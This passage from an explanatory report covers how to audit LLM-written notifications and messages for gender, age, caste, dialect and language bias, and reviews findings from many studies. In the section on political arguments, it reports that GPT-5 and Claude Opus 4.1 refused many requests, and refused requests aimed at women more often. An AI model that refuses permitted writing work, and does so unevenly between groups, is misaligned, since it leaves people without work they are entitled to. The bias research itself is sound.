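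The judge was also not fully consistent. When the order of a pair was swapped, its verdict on a category stayed the same in 75% of cases for personal messages and 81% for arguments. Averaging over 150 pairs removes much of this inconsistency, so the judge is useful for finding a general tendency, but it is a poor basis for blocking a single notification as too gentle.

Judging texts in languages other than English adds another source of error. Pauli and colleagues translated answers in 15 languages into English and had the judge score them again. The pattern across categories hardly changed, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. The total gap changed by less than 15% for most languages, but by 52% for Vietnamese. A company comparing the size of its gender gap in Vietnamese and Danish should not rely on one judge's totals.

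Judges can also favour longer text. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests for this by adding repeated sentences to an answer, which makes it longer and worse. A judge that prefers the padded version is responding to length rather than quality. An auditor could run the same test on notifications, and should in any case compare average lengths across groups, since a model might write 14 words to one group and 9 to another.

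### The gap that chance produces

Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a forceful message one time and a mild one the next. Two messages from a matched pair will therefore differ even if gender has no effect on the model's wording.

How large the difference will be is a standard calculation. Take two independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Their difference has standard deviation √2 × σ, and the average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives:

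average absolute difference = √2 × √(2/π) × σ = (2/√π) × σ ≈ 1.128σ

We can estimate the standard deviation (σ) of the PBI from Islam's figures for GPT-4o. The average PBI was 0.562 for men and 0.335 for women, a gap of 0.228, with a t-statistic of 3.15. Dividing the gap by the t-statistic gives a standard error of 0.072. With 220 messages per gender, the standard error is σ × √(2/220), so σ is about 0.76.

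If GPT-4o treated both genders identically, two single messages would therefore still differ by about 1.128 × 0.76 = 0.86 on average. That is nearly four times the gap Islam found between the group averages. The 0.86 is probably slightly too high for matched pairs, because 0.76 includes differences between themes, regions and ages, which are the same within a matched pair.

These random differences go in both directions and mostly cancel out in averages of 220 messages, so they do not explain Islam's gap of 0.228. But the gap is only 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen message for a man would be more forceful than one for a woman about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

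The noise becomes a serious problem when a study averages the sizes of the differences and ignores their direction, because differences can then no longer cancel out. A real shift of 0.228 would raise the average absolute gap only from about 0.86 to 0.88, which is too small a change to detect with a few hundred messages. Islam (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation*, took one message per prompt and reports average PBI gaps between matched messages of 0.74 to 1.10, both before and after attempts to reduce them. Those messages were longer and came from other models, so the noise may differ somewhat, but gaps of that size are roughly what identical treatment would produce. With 120 pairs, the average would also vary by about 0.06 from one run to the next, so small improvements are weak evidence of a real change.

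The total gap G_T has the same weakness because it also ignores direction. Suppose the scores in each category have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 150 pairs and no real difference between the groups, the gaps in the 19 categories would still add up to a G_T of about 1.2.

The remedy is to generate several messages from each prompt and compare their averages. The noise falls with the square root of the number of messages. Using the estimate for GPT-4o:

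| Messages per prompt | Average absolute PBI gap from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.09 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues used 25 answers per prompt. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, who worked with older models that continued sentences about people's jobs, found that their results began to settle at around 100. They also build the noise into the measure itself:

F(x) = B² / (V₁ × V₂)

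B is the average difference between texts written for one group and those written for the other. V₁ and V₂ are the average differences among texts written for the same group, one value for each group. If B is 0.66, V₁ is 0.60 and V₂ is 0.55, the result is B² / (V₁ × V₂) = 0.4356 / 0.33 = 1.32. A value near 1 means messages differ no more between the groups than within them.

Repeated messages from one prompt show only how the model handles that prompt. An auditor who wants to know whether an app tends to write more gently to women should use most of the test messages to cover different restaurants, dishes and occasions. Generating many messages per prompt is more useful for finding the particular prompts that lead to different wording for different groups, such as the one that brings up cooking.

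### Would any small edit have done the same?

Changing "female" to "male" in a prompt can alter a language model's output even without gender bias, because models can react to almost any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, while rewording one sentence and keeping its meaning changed the answer in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

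They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice that had reported effects of gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than rewording did, and none of the five involved gender. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects beyond the model's ordinary randomness, but 12 of those were no larger than the effect of rewording, which repeated sampling alone would not have revealed.

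For a notification audit, this means adding a third prompt to each pair, one that keeps the customer's gender but changes something irrelevant, such as "Promote" to "Advertise". The irrelevant edit should be about as large as the gender edit, because the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14% as Yang and colleagues reworded more of the text. If switching to "Advertise" changes the tone as much as switching to "male" does, the auditor has no evidence of an effect specific to gender.

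This control can still detect real bias. When the researchers asked a model whether the subject of a short biography was a professor or a nurse, making the subject female consistently shifted the odds away from professor, although it rarely changed the final answer. However, finding no significant difference does not prove that there is none, because the reworded prompts may have changed the meaning slightly, which would make a real difference harder to detect.

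All these tests used questions with fixed answers, and the most sensitive measures need the model's probability for each answer. Those measures do not apply to free text, so an auditor of notifications would have to compare scores for the messages. An irrelevant edit might change the tone of any one message, but it shouldn't make messages warmer on average across 150 different requests. A consistent lean in one direction, like the one Pauli and colleagues report across all their models, is therefore harder to attribute to irrelevant edits than a high share of changed answers. A rewording control would still have made their case stronger.

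### Testing many measures at once

The usual threshold for significance accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test, so more tests produce more false alarms. Islam's emotion classifier has 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). If an auditor tests all 28 on messages from a model that treats women and men identically, an average of 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 labels will look significant. One or two significant labels are therefore not evidence of a difference.

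Islam tested for gender differences in emotion across two themes and three models, with 20 messages per gender for each combination of theme and model. If every emotion label was tested, that makes 168 tests, and about 8 would be expected to fall below the 5% threshold by chance. The paper lists 25 results below that threshold, so some of the differences are probably real, but there is no way to tell which.

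The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 28 labels, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0018. Only five of the 25 results pass, all from Llama 3.3. In four of the five, the average scores for women and men differ by 0.001 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference no reader would notice.

With 19 categories, Pauli and colleagues should expect about one false alarm per model. False alarms would usually fall in a different category each time, but in their results the same categories repeatedly show differences in the same direction. Repeating an audit on several models, or on a fresh set of prompts, is therefore a good protection against false alarms.

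Choosing a few measures before looking at the data also helps, because correcting for more tests requires more messages. An auditor running a single test needs about 175 messages per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, the size of GPT-4o's gender gap in PBI. Correcting for 28 tests doubles that to about 350.

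## Do models write differently to women and men, and to young and old?

When a prompt states the recipient's gender, language models tend to write more warmly to women and more directly to men. They also change their style with the recipient's age, though less consistently. The evidence comes from persuasive messages, bedtime stories and career advice, not from notifications. Most of the prompts stated the person's gender or age, whereas a notification system may have only a first name or an order history.

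### Warmth for women, directness for men

Pauli and colleagues ran the broadest test of messages, comparing matched pairs from 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. For one pair, Llama 3.3 was asked to write messages persuading the user's sibling to learn a language with the user. It described this to a brother as "a game-changer" for careers and travel, but wrote to a sister about quality time together.

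All 13 models tended to write more affectionate and polite messages to women, with more emphasis on the relationship and more appeals to emotion. Their messages to men tended to be more direct and more focused on the task, with more appeals to logic. Political arguments for female and male audiences differed in the same ways.

The models also used different reasons for women and men. Arguing against a carbon tax, Llama 3.3 wrote to women about the price of groceries for single mothers and low-income families, and to men about job losses in male-dominated industries. Its arguments used "child" 31 times for women and 4 times for men, and "innovation" twice for women and 27 times for men. Given the same facts about Lantern Kitchen, a model could similarly describe the dumplings to women as a family dinner and to men as a quick meal after work.

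The instructions may explain part of this. Pauli and colleagues told every model to act as "a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups" and, for arguments, to target a female or male audience, which is close to asking for different text. The prompts for personal messages only mentioned, for example, a female coworker, so they are better evidence of what a model does with a gender field it hasn't been told to use. The argument prompts are more like a segment prompt such as "Write for busy mothers".

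The results for arguments cover only ten models because the other three often refused to write them. GPT-5 refused 84.7% of requests aimed at women and 69.3% of those aimed at men, a difference too large to be explained by chance with 150 requests for each group. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 46% for women and 40% for men. No model refused to write a personal message, and models are also unlikely to refuse to write a notification offering dumplings. But an app that sends political news should check whether one group gets fewer messages.

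Upgrading to a newer model does not reliably reduce bias. GPT-5 had a significantly larger total gender gap in personal messages than the older GPT-4.1. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), which had 12 models invent 120,000 people, also places GPT-5 among the most biased models and GPT-4o among the least.

A larger study found the same pattern in longer texts. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for a daughter or a son. Agentic words were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons, and communal words were 6.7% less frequent. The balance tilted towards agentic words for sons in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, although in one the difference was too small to be certain. GPT-4.1 mainly used fewer communal words for sons, while Gemma 3 12B mainly used more agentic ones, so an audit that counted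 only one kind of word would have missed one of these models.

The gender gap also appears in other languages. Pauli and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write the personal messages in 15 languages besides English, and the differences mostly went in the same direction. The gap was larger in Chinese than in any other language except English. They found no correlation between the size of the gap and gender inequality in the country where the language is mainly spoken, though 15 languages are too few to rule out a weak one. The prompts were all in English, so the results might differ with prompts in another language, and they might also differ with another model.

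### How large are the differences?

The energy messages in Islam's study show the size of the gender differences more clearly, because their scores come from counting words. The table shows the average for men minus the average for women, based on 220 messages per gender from each model. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Large 2.1 |
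|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.12* | +0.14* | +0.12* |
| Agency verbs | +0.18* | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Imperatives per message | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.20* |
| Persuasion Bias Index (PBI) | +0.23* | +0.13* | +0.06 |

Certainty is the only part of the index that differs significantly in all three models, and the other parts are weaker evidence. Agency verbs are more common in messages to men in one model and in messages to women in the other two, where the difference is not significant. Imperatives are slightly more common in messages to women in every model, but they carry little weight in the PBI. A Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.004. The three certainty gaps and GPT-4o's PBI gap remain significant after the correction, but the other three initially significant results do not.

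The certainty gaps are between 0.28 and 0.35 standard deviations. The PBI gaps are 0.30 for GPT-4o, 0.20 for Llama and 0.08 for Mistral. A short message usually contains only one or two words that count towards certainty, so its score is nearly always −1, 0 or 1. On that basis, GPT-4o's hedged messages outnumbered its confident ones by 41 for women and 14 for men, out of 220 messages for each group. The difference is equivalent to adding a hedge to about one message in eight.

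Some of the hedges come from communal phrases such as "together, we can", so the certainty gap that Islam reported and the warmth that Pauli and colleagues found could partly be the same effect.

Notifications are so short that a difference in word frequency would rarely show in a single one. In the bedtime stories, agentic words made up 34.9 of every 1,000 words for sons and 32.1 for daughters. At the same rates, if notifications were 12 words long, about every 30 messages to men would contain one more agentic word than the same number to women. Amina would never notice, but the app could still be using more agentic words for men across millions of messages. A difference in subject, such as housework or delivery time, would be much easier to see.

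Formality has no clear gender pattern. Llama 3.3 wrote more formally to women in Islam's test, but the differences for GPT-4o and Mistral were not significant. *It's How You Ask* (2026) requested emails, job applications and resignation letters, varying the style of the request rather than the recipient's stated gender. Requests in a style associated with women got plainer and less formal drafts. The drafts did not differ in politeness, although requests in that style were at least seven times as polite. The drafts were for users to send to other people, so the result would matter for notifications mainly if an app included a customer's reviews or support chats in the prompt.

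### Does more context widen the gap?

Islam concludes that adding context amplifies the differences between groups. The claim rests on comparing 1,320 messages, whose prompts included a theme and a US region, with 48 whose prompts gave only gender, age band and position on energy.

This comparison cannot show amplification of style or persuasive force, because Islam considered the minimal set too small to test either. The larger set has a certainty gap, but no one knows what it would have been without the theme and region. Islam measured word choice in both sets, but used categories of words in one and mainly individual words in the other. In the minimal set, agentic words leaned towards men in all three models, so at least that difference appeared without extra context. Communal words leaned towards women only in Llama.

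A fair test would require few resources. Generating 28 messages from each of the 16 minimal prompts would give 448 per model, about as many as in the larger set, and researchers could then apply the same measures to both. The answer may also depend on the kind of context. A theme such as patriotism leaves room for assumptions about what a group values, whereas a dish, a price and a delivery time might leave less.

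The evidence that instructions matter is stronger. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) measured the share of agentic sentences in essays that a language model wrote about people from their biographies. With neutral instructions, the share was 61.0% for men and 59.1% for women, a difference that could be due to chance. With deliberately biased instructions, the share for men hardly changed, at 63.1%, while the share for women fell to 28.8%. These essays describe people rather than address them, but the effect is large enough to give a company good reason to review its segment prompts before looking for subtler causes.

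The neutral condition also showed which group's text had changed. Islam and Pauli and colleagues compared women only with men, so their results cannot show whether a model softens messages to women or sharpens messages to men. *Towards Equitable AI* (2025) includes a neutral baseline and tests texts about as short as notifications. ChatGPT wrote 1,700 slogans for financial products, some for particular groups (such as "Savings made easy, man-style!" for men) and others for "any individual".

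### The same job, different advice

In October 2026, Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reported that chatbots gave the same job candidate different salary advice depending on gender. The story was based on *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, a study in which Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. They kept the candidate's qualifications, occupation and circumstances the same for women and men.

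In the first 6,000 requests, the candidates stated their gender and asked open-ended questions. The recommended salaries were $2,408 higher for men on average. The other 80,000 requests signalled gender only through first names and pronouns, which is closer to the information a notification system might have. These requests went to Meta's Llama 3.3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. All four recommended higher salaries to men, by between $1,594 (Llama) and $15,915 (Claude).

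The average gap across the four models was $5,820, but Claude accounts for most of it. The other three average about $2,450, and Born and colleagues advise looking at each model separately.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. The odds of a higher ranking for women than for men were 2.32 times as great for remote or hybrid work and 2.26 times as great for parental leave. Company shares, relocation assistance and severance pay ranked higher for men. The rankings differed significantly between women and men for 24 of the 25 items. To check whether these differences followed stereotypes, Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each item with being a caregiver or a breadwinner. The items that the models ranked higher for women were mostly those that people associated with caregivers (the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.71).

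People ask a chatbot for this advice, whereas notifications arrive unrequested and rarely recommend a salary. The rankings are more relevant to notifications because they concern which benefit to mention. A careers app could send women "Ask about flexible hours before you sign" and men "Ask about shares before you sign". Each message would be reasonable on its own, and the recipients would not know that the other group had received a different one.

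Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is discrimination, even if the models accurately predict what women and men want on average. They also cite research in which the gender difference in demand for family-friendly terms shrank once people saw the long-term cost in pay. If so, a high click-through rate among women for the message about flexible hours would depend partly on the message omitting that cost.

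The results come from English-language prompts about US jobs, with names typical of White Americans. An earlier test of salary advice, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), also varied ethnicity. Recommendations differed significantly in more than 27% of the pairs of groups it compared, against about 5% expected by chance. Some models recommended lower salaries to women, people of colour and people of Hispanic origin.

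### Younger and older readers

The clearest age difference in Islam's messages is in formality. All three models wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to any older age band. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.05 to 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.09 to 0.15 for Mistral. Llama had the strongest overall age effect, but its published gaps between bands are inconsistent with one another.

The evidence that models write more warmly to older people is weaker. Islam states that words such as "kind" and "caring" are most over-represented in messages to people over 65, but the paper's own figures are highest for ages 45 to 64 in all three models, and those ratios need recalculating from the messages. The larger set supports the claim somewhat, since the words most typical of GPT-4o's messages to over-65s include "dear", "warm", "safety" and "grandchild".

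The results also do not support the paper's statement that messages to young people are more assertive. The youngest band did not have the highest PBI in any model. GPT-4o and Llama scored highest for ages 45 to 64, and Mistral for over-65s. A company that switched from GPT-4o to Mistral might therefore start putting more pressure on older customers than on middle-aged ones, instead of less.

Warm wording can be condescending, and counting kind words would not detect this. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, studied 594 short stories by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1. The prompts named an everyday subject, such as online banking, and asked for a story "for" an older adult, a younger adult or a person. Stories about older adults often centred on loss and familiar routines, and younger characters helped them or made decisions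 for them. The sentence in the title is friendly to Margaret, but it implies that her eagerness is surprising. A notification such as "It's never too late to try ordering online!" would do the same and probably score well for warmth.

When the prompt gave no age, the models mostly wrote about younger adults. Notification prompts that omit age may therefore produce text aimed at younger adults, so an auditor should compare messages for each age band with messages that specify no age.

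Age may matter more than gender in some kinds of text. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models explain their judgements about social situations. Making a person older often added language about respect and deference, while changing the person's gender had a smaller and less consistent effect. Changing the country had a larger effect than either.

### Combined groups and non-binary people

Separate averages for gender and age can hide differences that affect only a particular combination of the two. Every prompt in Islam's study specified both, but the paper does not analyse the combinations. With eight combinations and 440 messages per model, each combination would have only 55 messages, far fewer than the about 175 needed to detect a gap of 0.3 standard deviations.

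In a test described by Stanford (2025), ChatGPT wrote CVs that made imaginary women younger and less experienced than imaginary men. When it rated the CVs, it gave older men the highest scores, even where women's CVs had started from the same information. A CV describes a person to an employer, so this is weak evidence about notifications, but a check of age alone could have missed the disadvantage to older women. *When LLMs Imagine People* likewise found that groups that seemed fairly treated on their own could show larger disparities in combination. For India, *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) provides 31,734 pieces of financial advice from GPT-4o for testing gender together with caste or district.

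Most of this research, including the studies by Islam and by Pauli and colleagues, leaves out non-binary people. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants read text that ChatGPT had written in response to prompts about a non-binary person, a woman, a man or simply a person. They found the text about non-binary people stereotyped and condescending, often because it reduced a person's life to a struggle with gender. Some liked the neutrality of the text about "a person", while others felt left out by it. There is no reason to mention gender in an offer of dumplings, so neutral wording seems the safer choice there.

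### What would people have written?

The main audits of messages and advice show that models write differently to women and men. None of them asked human writers to answer the same prompts, so they do not show whether copywriters would do this more or less than models.

Other comparisons only partly fill this gap. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found that emails written by language models were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied more and were sometimes curt, but it did not compare emails to women with emails to men. On age, Sojib and colleagues cite a study in which language models expressed less hostility towards older people than humans did, but about as much well-meaning ageism, which assumes that older people need help.

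The baseline also depends on what a company did before. If it sent everyone the same template, any gender gap in the wording is new. If its marketing staff wrote separate campaigns for women and men, a language model could make the gap larger or smaller. The company could find out which by scoring its old campaigns with the same measures.

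## Do region, language and ethnicity change the text, even when only implied?

A prompt that leaves out a customer's ethnicity and income can still imply them through a first name, an address or old support chats. Language models respond to such clues in some tasks but not others. For example, a name can change the salary a model recommends but may not change the wording of an email. Most of the evidence comes from financial advice and chatbot answers. One audit tested a model that rewrites notifications, but it looked at the people mentioned in the text, not the recipients.

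### Summaries on the lock screen

Apple Intelligence, the AI software on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, summarises incoming notifications, so a message's wording can change again after an app sends it. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics, tested the language model behind these summaries. The researchers wrote 200 news stories in four versions, each giving the main character a different ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was White, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

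This result concerns how summaries describe people mentioned in a message, not whether summaries differ by recipient. Amina would see the same kind of summary as anyone else who received the same text. The result matters for notifications about people, such as news alerts or messages that introduce a chef.

Other tests used ambiguous text. In more than 70,000 scenarios, a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different professions. The model assigned the pronoun to one of them in 77% of summaries, and 67% of those choices followed a gender stereotype, such as "she" for the nurse, compared with about 50% if it had chosen at random. Another 900 scenarios covered other attributes, including religion, disability and sexual orientation. In one, the text didn't specify which of two clients had tested positive, and the model's summary attributed the positive result to the gay client.

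Apple's model invented a link like this in 15% of the 900 scenarios, and 72% of the links matched a stereotype. For Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third of the size, the figures were 6% and 59%. Apple's model therefore added a stereotype in about 11% of scenarios, and Gemma in about 3.5%.

AppleInsider objects that the researchers deliberately made their inputs ambiguous, and that real messages may not contain such pronouns. AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are not natural notifications. Most messages make clear who did what, so the error rate in real summaries is probably below 77%. But ambiguity doesn't explain the difference from Gemma, which received the same scenarios. The objection also doesn't apply to the ethnicity test, where every story stated the person's ethnicity, or to a test on 200 real BBC headlines. In the headline test, summaries kept women's first names 80%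 of the time and men's 69%.

A more serious problem is that the researchers used the model through Apple's developer tools. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* describes add-ons Apple trained for particular tasks, including summarisation. If the feature on phones uses such an add-on and the audit did not, real summaries could be better or worse than the audit suggests.

Apple has since released a newer model. Apple reports that human graders preferred the new model's text on 45.6% of prompts, against 23.3% for the 2025 version, but the announcement contains no results on stereotypes. Apple had also switched off summaries of news alerts after false headlines, including one that said a murder suspect had shot himself. The summaries returned with iOS 26, according to heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*.

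### Addresses and castes

A prompt might include the customer's district so that the message can mention a nearby restaurant. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Kriti Mahajan tested whether naming a district changes financial advice. GPT-4o advised fictional Indian users and estimated their wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice. One set of prompts covered 777 districts, each with 30 users who differed only in gender, education and employment.

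GPT-4o's estimates were higher for richer places. Across states, their correlation with economic output per person was between 0.79 and 0.89. Across districts, their correlation with night-time brightness, a rough sign of economic activity, was only 0.17 to 0.45. GPT-4o ranked states fairly accurately, but that doesn't show that a customer's district is a good guide to their budget.

Mahajan asked for estimates of money. A notification prompt would not, but the same associations could still affect whether a model mentions the dumplings' low price or how quickly they will arrive.

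Mahajan also concludes that naming the district sharply reduces the gender gap. In prompts without a district, men ended up with 46.8% more than women on average. With a district, the difference was 7.9%. But the users also differed in age:

| Users | Age | Men's average lead after advice | Men's median lead after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No district, all users | 18 to 70 | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| No district, 25-year-olds only | 25 | not reported | 6.7% |
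| With district | 25 | 7.9% | 15.4% |

Age probably explains most of the fall, because the paper's tables show that the district prompts were limited to 25-year-olds, although its text says this of the caste prompts. When the prompt named no district, GPT-4o's average estimate of initial wealth rose from about 14,000 rupees at age 25 to 699,000 at age 70, so older users dominate that average. Among 25-year-olds, the median gap was larger when the prompt named a district. A company therefore has no reason to expect that adding an address to its prompts will make messages more even between women and men.

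The caste prompts stated a user's official category. Compared with the General category, which covers people outside the groups that India officially treats as disadvantaged, GPT-4o's estimates of total resources after the advice were lower by these amounts:

- 72,600 rupees for Other Backward Classes
- 114,000 rupees for Scheduled Castes
- 113,100 rupees for Scheduled Tribes

GPT-4o also changed the text, mentioning government schemes to 34% of General users, 56% of users from Other Backward Classes, 71% from Scheduled Castes and 74% from Scheduled Tribes. Some of this difference may be useful, because India reserves certain schemes for the last three groups. GPT-4o mentioned insurance to 28.5% of General users but only 22.9% of those from Scheduled Castes, which is harder to justify.

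When the prompt gave no caste, the advice was close to what General users received, and 36% of answers mentioned government schemes. Kantharuban and colleagues similarly found that, in the United States, advice given without identity cues resembled the advice given to White users. Leaving out a label can therefore produce text written for the more advantaged group. Mahajan did not test surnames, which often suggest caste in India and might appear in a customer's account.

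### First names

A first name often enters a prompt just because the message begins with a greeting. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested how users' names affect the responses of six OpenAI models. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers had the models answer the same requests under different names. The study covered millions of chats, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

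The researchers found no significant differences in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality. They also used a language model to look for harmful stereotypes, and subtracted cases where the stereotype was reversed. Suppose the models suggest engineering to John and teaching to Mary in 3% of pairs, and the opposite in 2%. The net rate is 1%, because most of the differences are probably due to chance.

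For gender, the rate was below 0.1% across random English requests. This probably understates the risk for notifications, because many chatbot requests, such as dividing 44 by 4, leave little room for a stereotype. Writing a catchy notification about dumplings is more like writing a story. The highest rates came from open-ended tasks such as story writing, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task.

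Stereotype scores were generally lower for race than for gender, although the language model's ratings matched human ratings less closely for race. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, since a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. In a notification system, other software normally chooses the restaurant, but a model could still advertise Lantern Kitchen as "a taste of home" to a customer called Mei and as "something different tonight" to one called Emily.

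Small changes to a request can also remove an effect. In one test, researchers asked a model for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often the model chose each meaning depended on which of two names the user had. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", this difference disappeared. This is another reason for auditors to test many versions of a notification prompt.

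Other tests of names have found larger differences. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) describes a 2024 audit by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko at Stanford. They asked models for advice about named people in 42 kinds of prompt. The advice was less favourable for names associated with women and racial minorities, and least favourable for those associated with Black women. In 2026, Born and colleagues found that first names and pronouns alone changed salary recommendations, including those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Yet in *It's How You Ask*, adding "Sign off as" and a woman's or man's name to a request for an email or job application had almost no effect on the draft.

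The task may explain the difference. A model that recommends a salary has to judge the person, whereas a model that drafts a routine email can use the name only as a signature. If so, a name should have little effect when a notification prompt supplies every fact and uses the name only in the greeting, and more effect when the prompt asks for "something this customer will like".

### The customer's own writing

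A notification prompt could include a user's reviews, searches and support chats, and the writing style can hint at who the user is. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) cites research that predicts gender from vocabulary and style.

*It's How You Ask*, by Van Koevering and Field at Johns Hopkins University, presents evidence that chatbots produce less polished workplace writing when people use language more common among women. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for workplace documents in two styles. The style associated with women had more hedges such as "maybe", questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "lovely", and "we" instead of "I". The other was more direct. Several reports covered the study in October 2026, including *When 'I think' costs you* (Dobson, 2026).

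No real users took part, so the results show what happens to anyone who writes in these styles, not how much the average woman loses. In one large collection of real chatbot requests, only about 5% of full-sentence requests contained a hedge, and fewer than 1% contained a question such as "isn't it?". The rewritten requests combined several such features, and human raters found them somewhat less realistic than genuine ones.

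Van Koevering and Field tested whether GPT-4 was merely copying the style of the request. The complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the draft. That doesn't rule out copying, because drafts also vary for many other reasons, so copying could account for the whole gap between the two styles while explaining only a small part of the total variation. A second test provides stronger evidence. It found that hedges and similar features carried over into the draft explained only part of the difference, and only for a few measures.

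The researchers also examined the internal activity of a small Llama model. A simple classifier distinguished the two styles with 98.8% accuracy but identified the gender of the added name with only 71.7%. The first figure is unsurprising because the two versions contained different words, and it doesn't show that the model had inferred the writer's gender.

Dialect can have a similar effect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared users who said they were Black, Singaporean or White with users whose instructions were in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English. Two models completed sentences from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics. Answers to the dialect instructions were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text but more negative, especially on politics and religion.

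The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model and deliberately used conspicuous features. A real review might contain fewer of these features, so its effect could be weaker.

Studies of attitudes give more consistently negative results. Haq and Saldías cite work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt mentioned race, but associated negative traits with African American English when race was not mentioned. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports how ten models responded to questions about speakers of the dialect as neighbours and as roommates. Nine models showed raised negative associations for neighbours, and all ten did for roommates. The models came from several parts of the world, so buying one developed outside the United States does not avoid the problem.

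These studies measured adjectives, and a delivery notification is unlikely to describe a customer as lazy or rude. Its tone, or the reasons it gives for ordering, are more likely to change, but the adjectives alone don't show by how much.

Ranking could add another difference between groups if an app tried to match each customer's style. According to research that Haq and Saldías cite, reward models trained on people's preferences were on average 4% less accurate on texts resembling African American English, and often scored the more standard version higher. A ranker built on such a model could reject messages in the customer's own dialect. Many customers might prefer that, since an app imitating the way they speak could easily sound mocking.

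Dialect effects are harder for outsiders to audit in notifications than in a chatbot. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by typing questions in different dialects into the mobile app and marking answers that were incorrect or unsure. Users can't type questions into a notification, so an outside auditor would need test accounts with matching orders but reviews in different dialects, and would then have to wait for the messages. The company could run the same test in an afternoon by changing the dialect of the reviews in its prompts.

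### Is the message as good in every language?

An app usually gets the language from the user's chosen setting or from the phone. Stereotypes can appear in whichever language the app uses. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) reports on StereoTales, a study by the AI-testing company Giskard, in which all 23 models tested in ten languages produced harmful associations. Pauli and colleagues also found gender differences in 16 languages.

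Models generally learn from much more text in English than in languages such as Bengali, so their Bengali may be less natural or less accurate. Training text is also scarce for dialects. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

A note about someone's language can also worsen a message in English. In another cited study, researchers added short biographies to multiple-choice questions for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. All three models answered less accurately and were more likely to be condescending when the biography described a user with limited English, little education or a home outside the United States. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the questions tested facts that a notification prompt would normally supply. But a field such as "English level: basic" could still lead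 a model to talk down to a customer, even if the field was included only to keep sentences short.

Apple's figures show how hard it is to judge quality from company announcements. Apple compared its new models with their predecessors in four groups of languages, one of which combines ten languages as different as Finnish, Hindi and Thai. A good average for that group could hide a poor result in Thai. Hindi summaries could also be better than last year's and still be worse than English ones.

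Apple's list of 25 languages does not include Bengali, so Amina's phone may stop summarising the delivery app's notifications if she switches the app to Bengali. That could be an advantage, given the results on invented links.

The app's own text is easier to check. The company could generate the same 200 offers in English and Bengali and ask Bengali speakers whether each message has the right price and delivery time, sounds natural, and fits on the lock screen.

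## Do tailored messages work, and can training on clicks widen the gaps?

Tailored messages sometimes do slightly better than a good message written for everyone, but badly matched ones can do worse. Training a model on clicks raises clicks. It could also widen gaps between user groups in several ways, though the evidence for that is mostly indirect. Most studies of these questions examine advertisements, charity appeals and political conversations rather than notifications.

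### A test with live advertisements

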